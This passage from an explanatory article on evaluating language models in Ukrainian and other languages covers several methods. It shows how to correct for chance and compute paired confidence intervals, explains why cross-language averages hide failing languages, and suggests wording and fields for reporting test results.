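The English score becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 and the Ukrainian score (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.49, so the ratio between them falls from 0.89 to 0.82. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same formula to put tests with different numbers of options on one scale. Even the corrected ratio depends on how hard the questions are. If the model got nearly all of them right in both languages, the ratio would be close to 1, even if it wrote Ukrainian badly.

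Chance level is harder to work out when there are no fixed options. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the actions models take, such as calls to other software, when they get the same task in different languages. Short sequences of actions often match even when the tasks are unrelated, so the researchers shuffled the tasks to measure how often this happens. After correction for these chance matches, models kept only 15% to 18% of their consistency when the language changed, compared with 71% to 73% before the correction.

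A simple program can beat random guessing without understanding anything. If C were the right answer to 30% of our questions, a program that always answered C would score 30%. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) therefore compares models with random guessing and always giving the most common answer. For correction tasks, the simplest baseline is to change nothing. On two of the twelve datasets in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), small models trained to turn informal spelling into standard spelling did worse than a program that copied the text unchanged.

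Native speakers' scores help to reveal faulty questions. If Ukrainian speakers scored 80% on the Ukrainian version and English speakers scored 93% on the English version, translation errors could explain the model's whole 8-point gap. The English questions need checking too. When Peter and colleagues corrected the maths test MGSM, they changed 22 of its 250 English originals.

Scoring errors can also distort the comparison with English. Peter and colleagues found that their original scoring program did not recognise Bengali numerals. This was the main reason Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 98.4% in English but 45.2% in Bengali. With better scoring and corrected questions, the Bengali score rose to 91.2%.

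Belarusian is closely related to Ukrainian but has far less text online. A score of 55% in Belarusian would suggest that a model can answer much of this test using what it learned from Russian and other Slavic languages. It wouldn't prove this, because the model may have trained on Belarusian too.

Translation into English raises the invented score from 62% to 67%, so the model has the skills to answer some questions that it gets wrong in Ukrainian. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a system for formal reasoning in several languages, leaving out the translation step lowered performance by over 3%. But in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), models still did poorly when they translated factual questions into English, answered them and translated the answers back, because errors accumulated over the three steps. Translation is also unsuitable for questions about Ukrainian spelling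 or grammar, because it removes the features being tested.

### How certain is the gap?

The 500 questions are a sample of all the similar ones that somebody could have written, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this uncertainty. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

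SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For the Ukrainian score this is √(0.62 × 0.38/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 58% to 66%. If researchers repeated the test with many new sets of questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true average on questions of this kind.

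The gap between the languages has its own interval. Because the model answered the same questions twice, we can pair the results:

| | Right in Ukrainian | Wrong in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 270 | 80 |
| Wrong in English | 40 | 110 |

The gap depends only on the 120 questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in the other. It is (80 − 40)/500, or 8 points, and its standard error is

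SE = √([(80 + 40)/500 − 0.08²]/500) = 2.2 points

The interval for the gap is therefore about 4 to 12 points. If the developer published only the two totals, readers would have to treat them as results from independent samples. The standard error would be √(2.2² + 2.0²), or 3.0 points, and the interval would widen to about 2 to 14. Pairing narrows the interval because questions that are hard in English also tend to be hard in Ukrainian. Developers should publish the result for every question, or at least the four counts above. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

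These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the test had five questions on each of 100 articles, a model that misread one article might get all five wrong, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formulas give. Averaging over translations of the same question causes a similar problem. MGSM's ten translated versions contain 2,500 questions but only 250 different problems. When Miller accounted for this repetition in MGSM results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, about what 700 independent questions would give.

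Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation programs are 40% to 60% too small. If our standard error were half its true size, the interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, and we could no longer rule out that the model does equally well in both languages.

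The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the test's set-up. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) gave models German exam questions with twelve wordings of the same instruction. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B scored from 42.4% to 48.9% depending on the wording, a range nearly as large as the gap in our example.

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, can matter even more. Kreutzer and colleagues had GPT-4o compare Aya's Japanese answers with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Aya won 10 percentage points less often than Qwen at temperature 0 and 43 points more often at temperature 1. Researchers should choose the wording and settings before they see any results, or report the range of scores across several combinations.

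### Why an average can hide a failing language

Developers often report one average over many languages. Suppose the developer of our invented model tested it in 20 languages. If its Ukrainian score fell from 62% to chance level, the average would drop by less than 2 points.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. Claims about a whole collection often did not hold for individual languages in it. The clearest example is UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark covering ten African languages. Its developers translated policies and conversations into each language by the same process and required a translation quality score of at least 70.

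| Translated material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policies fell below the limit, but the developers released them anyway. The average of all four scores, 87, hides this failure, and so does the average for Hausa alone, 80. Results therefore need to be reported separately for each task in each language.

Other problems appeared only when each language was examined separately. The paper on TukaBench, another safety test, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its developers had released only 300. Onuoha and colleagues examined 25 single-language portions across all the datasets and found a published figure for agreement between annotators in that language for only six. No dataset covered self-harm in Hausa.

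Smaller languages did not always do worse. For example, Swahili had misinformation data written in Swahili, while French had only translated data. One person graded each portion, and Onuoha and colleagues don't count how many collection-level claims failed, so the audit is good evidence that such failures happen, but it doesn't show how often.

Averaging scores across languages can also change how models rank. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared five leading base models on a European leaderboard, Mixtral 8x7B ranked second overall but fourth in languages with fewer than 10 million speakers.

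Comparing each language with English separately risks false alarms. If a model were equally good in English and 20 other languages, we would still expect about one of the 20 comparisons to show a statistically significant gap by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A common remedy is to divide that threshold by the number of comparisons.

### Which claims does the evidence support?

The claims in this table run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

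| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "Replies in Ukrainian" | Replies to open-ended requests, with Ukrainian speakers checking the language of a sample |
| "Does better than guessing on this Ukrainian test" | A 95% interval entirely above chance level and the best simple baseline |
| "Understands short Ukrainian texts" | Good scores on several kinds of reading test, with questions that speakers have checked |
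| "Writes correct Ukrainian" | Editors' error counts for the model's own writing and for similar texts by people |
| "Works for this task in Ukrainian" | Realistic examples of the task, and an error rate below a limit set in advance |
| "As reliable as in English" | The same tasks in both languages, with gaps smaller than a limit set in advance, including on safety |

A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the easier ones. Our invented model clearly does better than guessing, since the low end of its interval is 58%, well above the word-matching program's 38%. But it answered only with letters, so we don't know whether it can reply in Ukrainian.

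People need to check even that first claim. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), reviewers read 972 responses from language models and judged 61.4% to be in the requested language. They could not tell for another 12.7%, often because the answer was a single letter. Excluding those, the figure is about 70%. An automatic check agreed with the reviewers on 85.6% of responses, but it rarely detected mixed-language responses, which made up 9.5% of the total. Such a check could easily miss a few Russian words in an otherwise Ukrainian reply.

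To show that a model is as good in Ukrainian, researchers must first decide how large a gap they would accept, then show that the whole interval is below it. Failing to find a significant gap is not enough. If our test had only 50 questions, the same 8-point gap would have an interval of about −5 to 21 points, which includes zero only because the test is so small.

Showing that the gap between two languages is under a set limit takes a large test. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the model is equally good in both languages, but for 24% of the questions it answers correctly in only one language, as in our example. The researchers would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under the limit. They should also run the English test twice and compare the runs, since any difference between them can't be due to language.

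Equal scores across languages would still not make a model equally reliable in them, because users also need to know when to trust an answer. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. Part of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

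Safety needs separate evidence too, but Uppadhyay and colleagues found multilingual safety results for only 4 of the 23 model releases they reviewed.

### How to describe a language whose presence in training is unknown

A careful description separates the developer's documentation, the test results and any inference about the training data. For example, Vij and colleagues write that one of the models they tested "only officially lists English but exhibits capability in other languages". They report the official language list and the observed capability without guessing what the model was trained on.

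| What is known | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The documents don't mention Ukrainian | "The developer does not list Ukrainian. We do not know how much Ukrainian text the model was trained on." |
| Indirect evidence suggests that the data included Ukrainian | "The developer does not list Ukrainian, but the tokeniser and samples of the model's output suggest that it was trained on some." |
| A search of the published training data found none | "We found no Ukrainian in the training data. Our search could have missed a share below 0.001%." |
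| The documents list Ukrainian without an amount | "The developer lists Ukrainian but does not say how much Ukrainian text it used." |

If a developer has not said whether a model was trained on a language, a good score does not justify calling it a "new language" or an "unseen language", or claiming that the model "learned Ukrainian from Russian". "Zero-shot" can also mislead, because researchers often use it to mean that the prompt contained no worked examples, but readers may think the model had no training in the language.

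### What to include in a report

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a short standard summary of a model's test results that lists the languages tested and, for each ability, the test, scoring method and prompt type. They tried to complete this summary for three models using public documents, and found that claims about languages were often hard to connect to tests.

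Alibaba's release post for Qwen3 mentioned 119 training languages but did not clearly identify which ones the company had tested. Dhar and colleagues had to look up the languages in each test Alibaba cited, and counted 63, including Ukrainian. Google listed languages that Gemini 2.0 Flash was "trained to work on", without specifying whether it had tested the model in them.

The EvalCards form is preliminary, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers. It also has no separate fields for training data, the origin of a test or statistical uncertainty. The list below adds them, with entries for the invented model.

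| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and release date; instruction-tuned; temperature 0 |
| Known or estimated training data | Ukrainian not listed; amount unknown |
| Origin of the test | 500 unpublished questions on 500 articles, written in English, translated by people and checked by two other Ukrainian speakers |
| Prompt language | Instructions, articles and answer options all in Ukrainian |
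| Scoring | One letter per question, with the options in random order; chance level 25%, word-matching program 38% |
| Result and uncertainty | 62% (95% interval 58% to 66%); 8 points below English (paired interval 4 to 12) |
| Untested abilities | Writing, translation, knowledge of Ukraine and safety |
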